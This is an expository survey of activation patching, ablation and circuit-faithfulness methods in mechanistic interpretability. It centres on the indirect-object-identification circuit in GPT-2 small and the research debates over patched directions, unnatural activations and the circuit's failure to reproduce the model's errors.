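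Only heads move information between positions, and both prompts end with the same word, so replacing all 144 heads gives the last position the same contents as in the p_ABC run. That prompt provides little basis for choosing between "Mary" and "John", and the fall of 3.68 is the whole gap between the two prompts. Replacing the circuit alone causes a larger fall, because the remaining heads still process the original prompt and push the output towards "John".

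This result complicates a common test of a circuit, in which researchers remove the circuit and measure how much the model's performance drops. A larger drop doesn't necessarily mean that the circuit contains more of the mechanism, because part of the drop can come from heads outside the circuit whose effects the circuit had been offsetting.

### Interactions that single patches can miss

Kadu and colleagues ask whether patching one head at a time could detect an interaction between two heads at all. They consider a head A whose output feeds a later head B. When an experimenter patches A, the network recomputes B's output. When the experimenter patches B, A's output does not change. Many combinations of the two outputs therefore never occur.

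Suppose one number describes each head's output, $a$ for A and $b$ for B. Both are 0 in the unpatched run, and B normally copies A, so $b = a$ unless the experimenter sets it. Two candidate formulas for the logit difference are

$$Y_1 = a + b, \qquad Y_2 = a + b + 5a(b-a).$$

The extra term in $Y_2$ is zero whenever $a = 0$ or $b = a$, which covers every single-head patch:

| Intervention | $a$ | $b$ | $Y_1$ | $Y_2$ |
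|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch A and let B recompute | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch A and hold B at its old value | 1 | 0 | 1 | −4 |
| Patch both | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

We can use the last two rows to check whether B's effect is the same once A is patched. Moving $b$ from 0 to 2 adds 2 under both formulas when A is unpatched. When A is patched, it still adds 2 under $Y_1$ but adds 12 under $Y_2$. The difference between these two effects of B is 0 for $Y_1$ and 10 for $Y_2$. Kadu and colleagues measured the same four-run contrast on the IOI circuit.

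The number of formulas that single patches can't distinguish grows quickly with the number of heads. For straight-line connections and polynomials up to the third degree, single patches leave 30.0% of the dimensions of the space of formulas undetermined with two heads and 71.4% with five. Fewer terms can go undetected with other connections. If B depends on A through a normalisation, only terms of fifth degree or higher can go undetected, and if B depends on A through a softmax, no polynomial term can go completely undetected.

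Real activations don't lie exactly on such lines. In 185 runs with GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, Kadu and colleagues found that single patches could in principle distinguish all the third-degree formulas they considered. But in 171 of the runs, the interaction term that the connection predicted was more than ten times larger, in mean square, under joint patching than under single patches. Joint patching therefore makes such an interaction, if there is one, much easier to detect.

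### An effect that carries over

On the connection from S-Inhibition heads to name movers, the median change in the name mover's effect was 2.62%, or about 0.007 logits. This figure is an average over 256 combinations of replacement outputs. In the median run, the largest change from a single combination was 17.4% of the name mover's typical effect.

Single patches could not have predicted this result reliably. Kadu and colleagues fitted a third-degree formula to the single-patch data and used it to predict the contrast. The median error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for always predicting zero.

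Kadu and colleagues chose the replication's criteria after seeing the first results, and both criteria were lenient, which limits the evidence. One allowed any change below 0.10 logits, more than ten times what they had already observed. The other allowed any change below 1% of the full range of the name mover's effect. That range was typically about 6.5 times the ordinary effect, so the threshold was roughly 6.5% of the ordinary effect.

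The comparison with control heads failed because most of the controls' contrasts were too close to numerical noise to measure. Even a clear difference could have been due to depth, because the control heads were in layers 0 to 3 and the S-Inhibition heads were in layers 7 and 8.

The small contrast is compatible with the large interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found, because the experimenters held different things fixed. In a toy example, a name mover outputs 1 only if it receives both a steering signal $S$ and the name "Mary", and the result $Y$ equals its output. Across the two prompts, $S$ behaves like a head in an AND circuit, with a noising effect of 1, a denoising effect of 0 and an interaction of 1. If we instead force the name mover's output to a chosen value, as Kadu and colleagues did, $Y$ equals that value whatever $S$ is, so the four-run contrast is 0. The steering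 signal changes what the name mover writes but not what the model then does with it.

The two studies also changed different amounts of the model. Kadu and colleagues altered one S-Inhibition head and left the rest of the later layers' input unchanged. The interaction of −2.281 for L9H9 comes from changing the whole prompt around it, which also changes the other name movers and the negative heads. The name mover's effect can therefore depend very little on one S-Inhibition head and heavily on the model's overall state.

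### Patching measures a difference and ablation a level

Patching and ablation can disagree even when heads don't interact at all. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for a simplified network in which each component adds its own term to a score, and the sign of the score decides the answer. Let $k(x)$ be one head's contribution on prompt $x$. Patching the head's output from a donor prompt $d$ into a run on a receiver prompt $r$ changes the score by

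$$k(d) - k(r),$$

while deleting the head's contribution changes it by

$$-k(r).$$

A head's patching score depends on how much its contribution differs between the prompts, while its ablation score depends on how large that contribution is on the receiver, so a head can score high on either one and low on the other.

In Khemais's example, the score is −1 on the receiver prompt, so the model gives the negative answer. Two heads each contribute −0.5 there and would each contribute 1 on the donor. Patching either head raises the score by 1.5 to 0.5, which flips the answer. Ablating either head raises it by only 0.5 to −0.5, which leaves the answer unchanged. Either head is therefore sufficient to flip the answer when patched, but neither is necessary for the original answer. This pattern doesn't prove self-repair, since it occurs here without any other head reacting to the ablation. The interaction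 is zero, since patching a head changes the score by 1.5 in either direction.

Conversely, a head that contributes 3 to the score on both prompts has no patching effect, but deleting it lowers the score by 3. Zero ablation removes the constant part of a head's output, which patching leaves in place.

The theorem concerns ablation that deletes a contribution, and mean ablation can behave differently. If the replacement is the head's average over the two prompts, the score changes by

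$$\frac{k(d)+k(r)}{2} - k(r) = \frac{k(d)-k(r)}{2},$$

which is always half the patching effect. In the example it adds 0.75, still too little to flip the answer. An average over other prompts need not have this relation to the patching effect.

Khemais also studied a small transformer trained to look up values in a list, and found that one MLP mattered under both patching and weight removal, but far more under patching. Patching the MLP's output closed a median of 104% of the gap between the prompts and flipped the answer 85% of the time. After Khemais removed the corresponding directions from the MLP's weights, the model still answered 57% of the receiver prompts correctly. The simplified theory fits this network unusually well because the network has no final normalisation. In GPT-2, the final normalisation and the responses of later heads add interactions to the difference that the theorem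 describes.

In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) compared matched replacement with zero ablation on the same components of GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They used the gap between the two interventions to separate components that carry information about the prompt from those whose removal only disrupts the rest of the computation. On factual recall, the comparison identified early-layer components that carry such information and that standard importance scores underestimate.

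## Patched activations that the model would not produce itself

Zeroing a head's output can give the model a value that the head never produces, so activation patching copies the replacement from a run on a real prompt. The patched model may still be in a state it would not produce itself. Copying only part of an activation creates a vector with values from two prompts, and copying a head's whole output combines it with activations from a different prompt. The patched model may then give the expected answer through a computation it never uses without patching.

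### A direction that works when the whole activation does not

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction of an activation. Let $h$ be the activation in the original run, $h'$ the activation on the donor prompt and $v$ a vector of length 1. Patching along $v$ gives

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + \big[(h'-h)\cdot v\big]\,v ,$$

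which leaves everything at right angles to $v$ unchanged.

Suppose the activation consists of two numbers and the output equals the second one. The activation is $(-1,0)$ on the original prompt and $(1,0)$ on the donor prompt, so the output is 0 on both.

| Direction patched | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | $(1,0)$ | 0 |
| $(1,0)$ | $(1,0)$ | 0 |
| $(0,1)$ | $(-1,0)$ | 0 |
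| $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ | $(0,1)$ | 1 |
| $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ | $(0,-1)$ | −1 |

The first number differs between the prompts, but no later part of the model uses it. Makelov and colleagues call its direction disconnected. They call the second number's direction dormant because that number could change the output but is 0 on both prompts. Patching either number alone does nothing. Patching along the diagonal $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ projects the difference of 2 in the first number onto that diagonal, which adds 1 to each number and changes the output. Patching along the other diagonal has the opposite effect on the output, so the two effects cancel when an experimenter patches the whole activation.

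### The layer 8 MLP in the IOI task

Makelov and colleagues looked for a real case in the position signal, which the S-Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 send to the name movers. They patched the layer 8 MLP at the last token. This MLP comes between the two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for it. It computes 3,072 hidden numbers and multiplies them by a matrix that outputs 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no effect on the output.

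The researchers learned the direction by gradient descent, with a method called distributed alignment search (DAS). They trained it so that patching would make the model behave as if the two names were in the same order as in the donor prompt. They tested it on new names and sentence templates, using pairs of prompts that differed only in the order of the names. For comparison, they learned another direction in the residual stream just after layer 8.

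| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, whole hidden activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, only the part that the output matrix reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, only the part that it ignores | 0% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, whole | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
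| Residual stream, only the part that the name movers' queries read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, only the part that they ignore | 13.9% | 0.4% |

A fall of 100% means the model no longer prefers either name. Patching along the learned MLP direction removed almost half of the preference, which on its own would suggest that this MLP carries the position signal. But patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that the output matrix ignores, most of the effect disappeared. That ignored part also separated the two name orders much better than the rest did, as expected from the two-number example.

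They could even find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. Finding such a direction is therefore weak evidence about what the MLP learned.

The residual stream passed the same checks. Its learned direction was similar to the one that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the names (a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions), and the S-Inhibition heads write to it. The 123.6% for the whole stream is close to the 128% fall that Wang and colleagues measured when they inverted only the position signal.

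Another possible explanation of the MLP result is that the MLP contains two subspaces that both carry the position signal and normally cancel. Patching one of them would then reveal a signal that the MLP really carries. Makelov and colleagues accept that their experiments can't rule this out, but they consider it unlikely because near-exact cancellation should be rare, and because the same argument would imply that almost every MLP between two communicating heads contains cancelling subspaces.

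### The reply by Wu and colleagues

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, reject the word "illusion". They regard these directions as a real part of how a network represents information, and they argue that a good direction can fail the test that removes the ignored part.

Their example is a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' paper. It turns an input $x$ into the hidden activation $(x,0,x)$ and outputs twice the second number plus the third, which is $x$ again. Makelov and colleagues treat the third number as the one that carries the signal. Patching it from a run with $x=5$ into a run with $x=1$ changes the output from 1 to 5. The direction $(0,0,1)$ is the sum of $(0,-0.4,0.8)$, which does not affect the output, and $(0,0.4,0.2)$. Patching with only $(0,0.4,0.2)$ raises the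 output to 1.8, a fifth of the original increase, so the test would classify the good direction as illusory.

This figure depends on leaving the shortened vector at its new length. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling it to length 1 would make the loss larger, but here the rescaled patch gives 5, the full effect. The misleading direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ also keeps its full effect after rescaling. Without rescaling, it keeps 40%, twice as much as the good direction. The test therefore fails in this network either way, which supports Wu and colleagues' main point. The network's single output depends on only one direction, so every shortened vector points along it. The MLP in GPT-2 has 768 outputs, so the test can be more informative there.

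Wu and colleagues also doubt that the MLP experiment found anything that needs explaining. Patching the direction switched the answer in only 4.2% of cases, although the model solves the task about 92% of the time. They point out that a percentage fall in logit difference can look large when almost nothing has changed. For example, the fall is about 50% if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. This is a fair warning about the measure, but the model prefers the right name much more strongly than that on IOI prompts. The logit difference is typically 3.5, so a fall of 46.7% removes about 1.6. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a lot for one component, because three such components together would switch the answer.

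The objection is stronger for a second experiment. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, for example to make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues reply that when a direction is trained and tested on the same pair, training may only have found a way to produce the donor's answer.

The two groups agree on much of the evidence. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, patching along a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 switched the answer in about 70% of cases, compared with only 4% for a direction in the MLP. They conclude that the MLP carries hardly any position information. They also expect directions like the one in the MLP to be common.

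They then trained directions on single heads of layer 8, and none switched any answers. Leaving out L8H6 or L8H10, both S-Inhibition heads, most reduced the effect of a direction trained on all the heads together, but those two heads alone switched less than 20% of answers.

The remaining dispute is mostly about what a successful patch is evidence for. The 46.7% result shows that a change inside the MLP can shift the model's preference, but not that the MLP shifts it when the names change order. The −8% result from patching the whole activation is evidence that the MLP does not do this.

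Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) turn this comparison into a general check in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They prove that for small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular directions add up to the effect of patching the whole activation. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole activation only if patching the remaining directions moves the output the opposite way, as patching the second diagonal does in the two-number example.

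Training can favour such directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz used DAS with its usual objective on movie reviews, at the last state before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Patching the learned direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole state did. Across fourteen models, most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole state. The usual objective may also explain why Makelov and colleagues' residual stream direction scored 140.7% when the whole stream scored 123.6%. But on IOI prompts with twenty names, even the best direction at the last state had a smaller effect in every model than replacing the whole state.

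### Mixing parts of natural activations

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, ask more generally when an intervention takes an activation outside its natural range. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1, with the points $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of $(1,0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0,1)$ gives $(1,1)$, which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre.

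Mixing numbers from different natural activations is always safe only if every combination of those numbers is also natural. Grant and colleagues prove that, if the set of natural activations is convex, this holds only when the set is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Any dependence between the numbers therefore makes some mixtures unnatural.

Grant and colleagues also compared natural and altered activations for three common methods in large language models: adding the average difference between two classes, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and DAS. All three produced activations that were further from the natural distribution than other natural samples were. They stress that this difference alone does not make a method's conclusions wrong.

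A patched activation can differ from any the model would produce itself. The difference is harmless if later layers do not use it, and it can be harmless if they use only the sign of a number and the patch changes only its size. A difference that does not affect the final answer could still mislead someone studying the layers in between, so whether it matters depends on the claim being tested.

Harmful cases involve hidden pathways, which are parts of the network that natural inputs leave inactive. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which one unit outputs

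$$\max(0,\ h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4).$$

The natural activations of class A are $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, and those of class B are $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$. The unit is 0 for all four. Adding the mean of A minus the mean of B, $(0.5,0.5,0,-0.5)$, to the first B activation gives $(0.5,0.5,1,-0.5)$, and the unit becomes 0.5. The network now answers A, as intended, but only because of a unit that contributes nothing to its natural A answers.

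The same change can have effects that the experiment doesn't reveal. Grant and colleagues added a context signal and a third possible answer, C, to this network. With the patch, the network answers A when the signal is below 0.75 and C when it is above that. Without the patch, the network never answers C when the signal is below 1. An experimenter who tested only signals below 0.75 would miss this difference.

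Grant and colleagues add a term to DAS training that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this brought patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. They note that even a smaller deviation can still activate a hidden pathway.

### Planted pathways and detectors

Methods for detecting patches that succeed for the wrong reason are hard to test, because nobody knows in advance which patches in a real model do so. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small and three larger models. Each planted unit switches on only above a threshold that no benchmark prompt reaches, so the model's normal answers stay the same. If a patch produces the donor's answer with the pathways enabled but not with them disabled, it succeeded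 through a planted pathway.

Some pathways used new units or pushed existing MLP neurons beyond their natural range. Others kept every neuron within its range, and only the combination was unnatural. Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, choosing "is" or "are" and choosing "he" or "she". They scored how well each detector picked out the interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

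| Detector | Some units leave their range | All units stay in range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the patched activation to the nearest natural one | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance, which allows for correlations | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Grant and colleagues' test of the unnatural part | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Forcing later neurons into their natural ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
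| Also moving later activations towards natural ones | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance at the patched site was often worse than chance at distinguishing planted pathways from genuine successes. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can trigger a planted pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. This is a problem for tools such as *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying reward models, which flags patched activations by Mahalanobis distance and classes them as harmful if the patch also has a sizeable effect.

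The two best detectors rerun the model with MLP neurons downstream of the patch restricted to values seen in natural runs with the same answer, and measure how much of the preference disappears. They score high in the middle column partly because the planted pathways there depend on neuron values that this restriction excludes. The last column is the harder test, and no detector passed it on every model and task.

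The experiments also confirm that learned directions tend to rely on out-of-range pathways. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with these pathways, 81–100% of its successes on the "he" or "she" task relied mainly on them. In GPT-2 small, penalizing unnatural later activations cut that share from nearly 100% to under 5%.

In the unmodified models, standard interventions almost never showed the problem. No successful patch of the whole residual stream at one position relied heavily on out-of-range neurons, including on IOI prompts in GPT-2 small. At most 0.8% of successful patches with ordinary DAS did.

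A restricted form of DAS gave a different result in one model, Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and Chen did not let it use the direction that ordinary DAS had found or the one or four directions in which natural activations vary most. In Qwen, about 30% of its successes on the "is" or "are" task then relied heavily on out-of-range neurons, as did 12–14% on the "he" or "she" task. None did in GPT-2 small or the two Pythia models. Liu and Chen call the Qwen cases candidates, because without planted pathways they cannot confirm that the model never uses this mechanism itself.

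In the models with planted pathways, the same check detected 80–94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that used out-of-range pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range ones. It can therefore rule out only hidden pathways that are out of range.

### Replacing a whole head

Replacing all of L9H9's output with its value on another prompt is safer than patching one direction, because the patch copies everything the head wrote. A head is also less likely than an MLP to contain the kind of direction that Makelov and colleagues found, because its output matrix maps 64 dimensions to 768 and need not discard any of them. Some of what the head writes may still have no effect on later layers, so patching a learned direction inside a head needs the same comparison with patching the whole head.

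The patched output can still be unnatural in combination with the rest of the run. Replacing one head's output changes 64 of the 768 numbers that a layer's heads produce together. By Grant and colleagues' argument, the result is always natural only if every combination of head outputs can occur. Such independence is unlikely, since all twelve heads process the same prompt.

Another of their examples shows what can go wrong. Let the output be

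$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac12 h_3 + \tfrac12 h_4 ,$$

and think of $h_1$ and $h_2$ as the contributions of two heads that always cancel. On the original prompt the values are $(1,1,1,1)$ and $y=1$. On the donor they are $(3,3,-1,-1)$ and $y=-1$. Patching only $h_2$ gives $(1,3,1,1)$ and $y=-1$, exactly the donor's answer. The patched value is natural, yet in normal runs the difference between the prompts comes entirely from $h_3$ and $h_4$. Grant and colleagues consider such perfect cancellation unlikely in practice. Partial cancellation does occur in GPT-2 small, between the name movers and the negative name movers.

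Patches from p_ABC prompts create an odd combination of this kind. If L9H9's output comes from a prompt about Alice and Bob, it can promote "Alice" in a run whose prompt mentions only Mary and John. L10H7 normally suppresses a predicted name by attending to it earlier in the text, but here there is no "Alice" to attend to. A detector that examined only L9H9's output would miss this mismatch, because the model produces that output itself on the donor prompt. Donor prompts with the same two names avoid the mismatch.

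Liu and Chen's reassuring result for whole patches may not hold for patches of single heads. They replaced the entire residual stream at one position, which keeps the contributions of all earlier heads there together, whereas patching one head mixes two prompts at the same position. They also checked only MLP neurons, while S-Inhibition heads act mainly through the name movers' attention. Attention is worth checking because Tanyel and Ayvaz found that learned directions sometimes changed the answer, largely through attention, at places where patching the whole state had no significant effect.

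Path patching deliberately departs further from a natural run than ordinary patching does, by holding later heads at their old outputs. Kadu and colleagues showed that ordinary patches generally do not produce this kind of combination of activations. Many heads in layers 10 and 11 respond to L9H9, so measuring its direct effect puts GPT-2 small in a state it would not reach by itself.

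## Prompts on which the model gives the wrong name

GPT-2 small prefers the repeated name on a little under 1% of IOI prompts. If the 26 heads of the IOI circuit account for how the model chooses between the names, they should also account for these mistakes. Single patches can't show whether they do, so the heads have to be tested together by ablating all the others.

### Keeping the circuit and ablating the rest

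Wang and colleagues write $F(C)$ for the average logit difference when the MLPs and the heads in a set $C$ work normally and p_ABC averages replace the outputs of all other heads. The circuit keeps each head only at the position where it is supposed to act, so L5H5 works normally only at the second "John". They set three criteria, writing $M$ for the whole model.

Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model, so that

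$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

is small. It was 0.46, which means the circuit kept 87% of the model's 3.56.

Completeness requires the two to stay close when an experimenter removes the same heads from both. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

$$|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)|$$

should be small. This catches missing spares. If either of two groups of heads could do the task, a circuit with only one group would be faithful, but removing that group would leave the circuit with nothing and the model still working. Chen and colleagues point out a blind spot in a simpler version of the test, which removes the whole circuit and looks for the largest possible damage. It detects a missing head from an OR pair but not from an AND pair, because removing one head of an AND pair already does all the damage.

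Minimality requires every head $v$ to matter in some setting, so there must be a set $K$ of other heads for which

$$|F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\})) - F(C\setminus K)|$$

is large.

The circuit did well on completeness when Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole classes of heads. They then built the set $K$ of heads to remove greedily, adding at each step the head whose removal most changed the circuit's score, and found gaps of up to 3.09. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not interpret them.

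All 26 heads passed the minimality test, some narrowly. Removing L9H0 lowered the logit difference only from 0.45 to 0.41, even after the name movers and negative name movers had been removed. The test counts a change in either direction, so L9H6 passed even though removing it after L9H9 and L10H0 raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

On average, a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the model, closer than the full circuit did. But it failed the completeness test on random sets and whole classes, so this close match was weak evidence that it was the right circuit.

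### How the ablation changes the score

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed that the 87% depends heavily on how the test is run. Scores were lower with resampling than with averages, and lower when the other heads were ablated at every position. Ablating individual connections between components, instead of whole outputs, pushed the median score well above 100%. That is awkward for Wang and colleagues, who describe their circuit in terms of connections. Even using more p_ABC prompts for the averages raised the score.

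Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Their example is a small compiled model that reports the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections supplies only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every prompt. Zeroing that connection breaks the model, but resampling it with values from another prompt changes nothing, so whether it belongs in the circuit depends on the ablation. For IOI, mean ablation likewise tests only the choice of name.

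They also found that scores on single prompts could reach tens of thousands of percent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, attribute such extremes mostly to the formula, which divides the circuit's logit difference by the model's. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the score is 10,000%, even though both choose the right name. Wu, Tonin and Cevher also found that prompts written from different templates gave different circuits. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, two groups of templates had almost no connections in common. A circuit averaged over 15 templates may therefore not describe any of them exactly.

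Automated searches are sensitive to similar choices. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, varied the prompt sample, the method of averaging scores and the replacement values, and got very different circuits for the same task. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that patching made good scores easier to reach than mean ablation did, but produced less satisfying circuits, so resampling is not always the harder test.

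### A circuit that does better than the model

Wang and colleagues made GPT-2 small fail more often by repeating the right name in an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and the gift. The model then predicted "John" instead of "Mary" 23% of the time. When the added sentence repeated "John", the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause.

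In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit itself on similar prompts in which both names repeat. The circuit chose the right name almost every time, although an algorithm that drops repeated names should have had none left to output. Its logit difference was 2.72, compared with 2.12 for the whole model. When "Mary" was repeated twice more, the difference was 3.17 for the circuit and 1.23 for the model.

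The ablation caused the circuit's success on these prompts. The circuit keeps its duplicate token and induction heads only at the second "John", so the ablation removes their response to the second "Mary". The S-Inhibition head L8H6 attends about equally to the two repeated names in the whole model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the circuit, where the name movers then avoid the wrong name. When Nainani and colleagues restored ten connections from the second "Mary", the circuit's logit difference fell from above the whole model's 2.12 to 1.62. A search for further heads found no new name movers or S-Inhibition heads, so the model seems to use the same ones on these prompts.

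### Errors that the circuit does not make

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) examined the mistakes that GPT-2 small makes on ordinary IOI prompts, rather than on prompts designed to be difficult, such as those with two repeated names. They generated 100,000 prompts and found 884 on which the model ranked the wrong name above the right one. They ran each circuit on all 884 and on 10,000 of the others, and counted how often it gave the same name as the model in each group.

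An average over all prompts doesn't show whether a circuit reproduces the model's errors. A circuit that always gave the right name would reproduce none of them and still agree with the model on 99.1% of the 100,000 prompts.

Besides the 26-head circuit, Zhang and colleagues tested circuits from three automated methods. ACDC removes connections one at a time, EAP-IG ranks them by a gradient-based estimate of the effect of patching each one, and Edge Pruning learns which to keep. All three methods were designed to find circuits that match the model's full output distribution, including on prompts the model got wrong. In the table, faithfulness is the circuit's average logit difference divided by the model's, after subtracting an empty circuit's value from both. The other columns show how often the circuit's choice matched the model's.

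| Circuit | Faithfulness, mean ablation | Model right, mean ablation | Model wrong, mean ablation | Model right, resampling | Model wrong, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 connections | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

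Under mean ablation, the 26-head circuit gives the right name on about 85% of the prompts the model gets wrong. Under optimal ablation, which uses constants trained to match the model's output, the circuit matches the model's errors slightly less well, reproducing only 10.0% of them.

Resampling seems to help, but much of the gain probably comes from the circuit making more mistakes of every kind. The percentages imply that, across all 100,000 prompts, the resampled circuit reproduces about 360 of the model's errors and adds about 8,700 of its own. So the model shares only about 4% of the circuit's errors, compared with roughly a fifth under mean ablation.

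The model might also prefer the wrong name only weakly, in which case any small disturbance could reverse its answer. To check this, the researchers paired each error with a correct prompt on which the model's preference was about equally strong. Under mean ablation, the 26-head circuit still gave the same answer as the model on 94.9% of the correct prompts but only 14.8% of the errors. Weak preferences therefore explain little of the gap for this circuit.

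In a separate ACDC experiment, increasing the errors' weight in the search to half of the total raised agreement on the errors from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered agreement on correct prompts from 98.7% to 91.0%.

### Adding 63 nodes

Zhang and colleagues then looked for missing heads that would restore the errors. They treated each head at each of 25 kinds of position as a separate node, which gave 3,574 candidates outside the circuit. At each step, they used gradients to pick out promising nodes, then tested these singly, in pairs and in larger groups. Their score rewarded reproducing errors and penalised both extra nodes and a loss of more than half a percentage point on correct prompts. After the search, they removed every unnecessary addition, which left 63.

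They fixed this extension before testing it on 26,000 new prompts, including 225 errors:

| Circuit | Model's errors reproduced | Agreement on correct prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original 26 nodes | 14.22% | 99.34% |
| With 63 nodes added | 75.11% | 98.93% |
| With random additions of matched structure | 17.33–41.33%, median 29.33% | – |
| Original, with a constant added to the wrong name's logit | 20.44% | 98.93% |

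The extended circuit reproduced 169 errors instead of 32, while its agreement on correct prompts fell by 0.41 percentage points. Restoring almost any heads recovers some errors, but none of the random additions recovered nearly as many as the selected heads. The constant tests whether the extension merely makes the circuit favour the repeated name. At the same agreement on correct prompts, the constant recovered few errors, so the added heads must carry information about which prompts the model gets wrong.

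The extension also worked under resampling, which the search had not used. Agreement rose from 40.89% to 60.89% on errors and from 91.41% to 97.67% on correct prompts. On a further 5,200 prompts, however, the loss on correct prompts under mean ablation was 0.85 points, more than the half point the search allowed. The extended circuit is more than three times the size of the original and still misses 56 of the 225 errors.

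### The object and the name movers' queries

In one prompt, Courtney gives Sara a bone, and the model completes the sentence with "Courtney" instead of "Sara". Zhang and colleagues traced many such errors to the object being given. Heads not included in the original circuit carry information about this object, which changes what the S-Inhibition heads read at the second mention of the giver. This changes the name movers' queries, so the name movers attend more to the wrong name.

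To test this route, the researchers took the change in what the S-Inhibition heads read there and patched it into the queries of the original circuit's name movers, including the negative and backup ones, while holding the keys and values fixed. This alone produced the model's wrong answer on 120 of the 137 newly recovered errors.

They also replaced the object with "snack" in the prompts that supplied the added heads' information, while the circuit still ran on the original prompt. This restored the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. When they repeated the swap but held the S-Inhibition heads' outputs at their earlier values, 68 of those corrections disappeared. Most of the object's influence therefore passes through the S-Inhibition heads, and some takes other routes. The experiment does not show which property of the object matters.

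*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) had earlier found a hint that objects matter. It searched a million pairs of IOI and replacement prompts for those on which the circuit's output differed most from the model's. Six of the ten worst pairs involved a kiss or a necklace, although four of these used the same sentence about Erica and Justin. The paper suggested that parts of the model outside the circuit respond to romantic objects. The replacement prompts could change the object as well as the names, but changing the object should have made no difference if the circuit fully explained the choice of name.

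### The right name and the name movers' keys

Other errors begin at the right name, where the extension restores five layer 0 heads (L0H1, L0H3, L0H5, L0H6 and L0H10). Together with the MLPs that follow, these heads change how the model represents the name, and so change the keys that the name movers match against their queries. The name movers then attend to the name less and the negative name movers attend to it more, and both changes favour the wrong name.

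Patching only these keys from the extended circuit into the original one reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. Patching the keys at either mention of the wrong name, or at all the remaining positions, reproduced none. Since the query patch reproduced 120, at least 18 errors can be reproduced by either the query patch or the first key patch alone.

Wang and colleagues excluded these keys from their search. Their reasoning holds for the repetition signal, but a key can also make a particular name easier or harder to retrieve, regardless of what repeats later.

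### What the errors mean for the label

The wrong answers are consistent with the claim that name movers copy. In the query experiment, the name movers' keys and values stayed the same, and changing their queries was enough to make the circuit output the other name. Earlier tests had shown that these heads promote "John" to the extent that they attend to it. However, the patch also changed the queries of the negative and backup heads, so the experiment does not measure how much of each error comes from L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0.

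The errors change the account of what directs the name movers' attention. Wang and colleagues explained it by the repeated name and its position, and those signals are enough on most IOI prompts. The object and the representation of the right name also affect their attention, and on some prompts they determine the answer.

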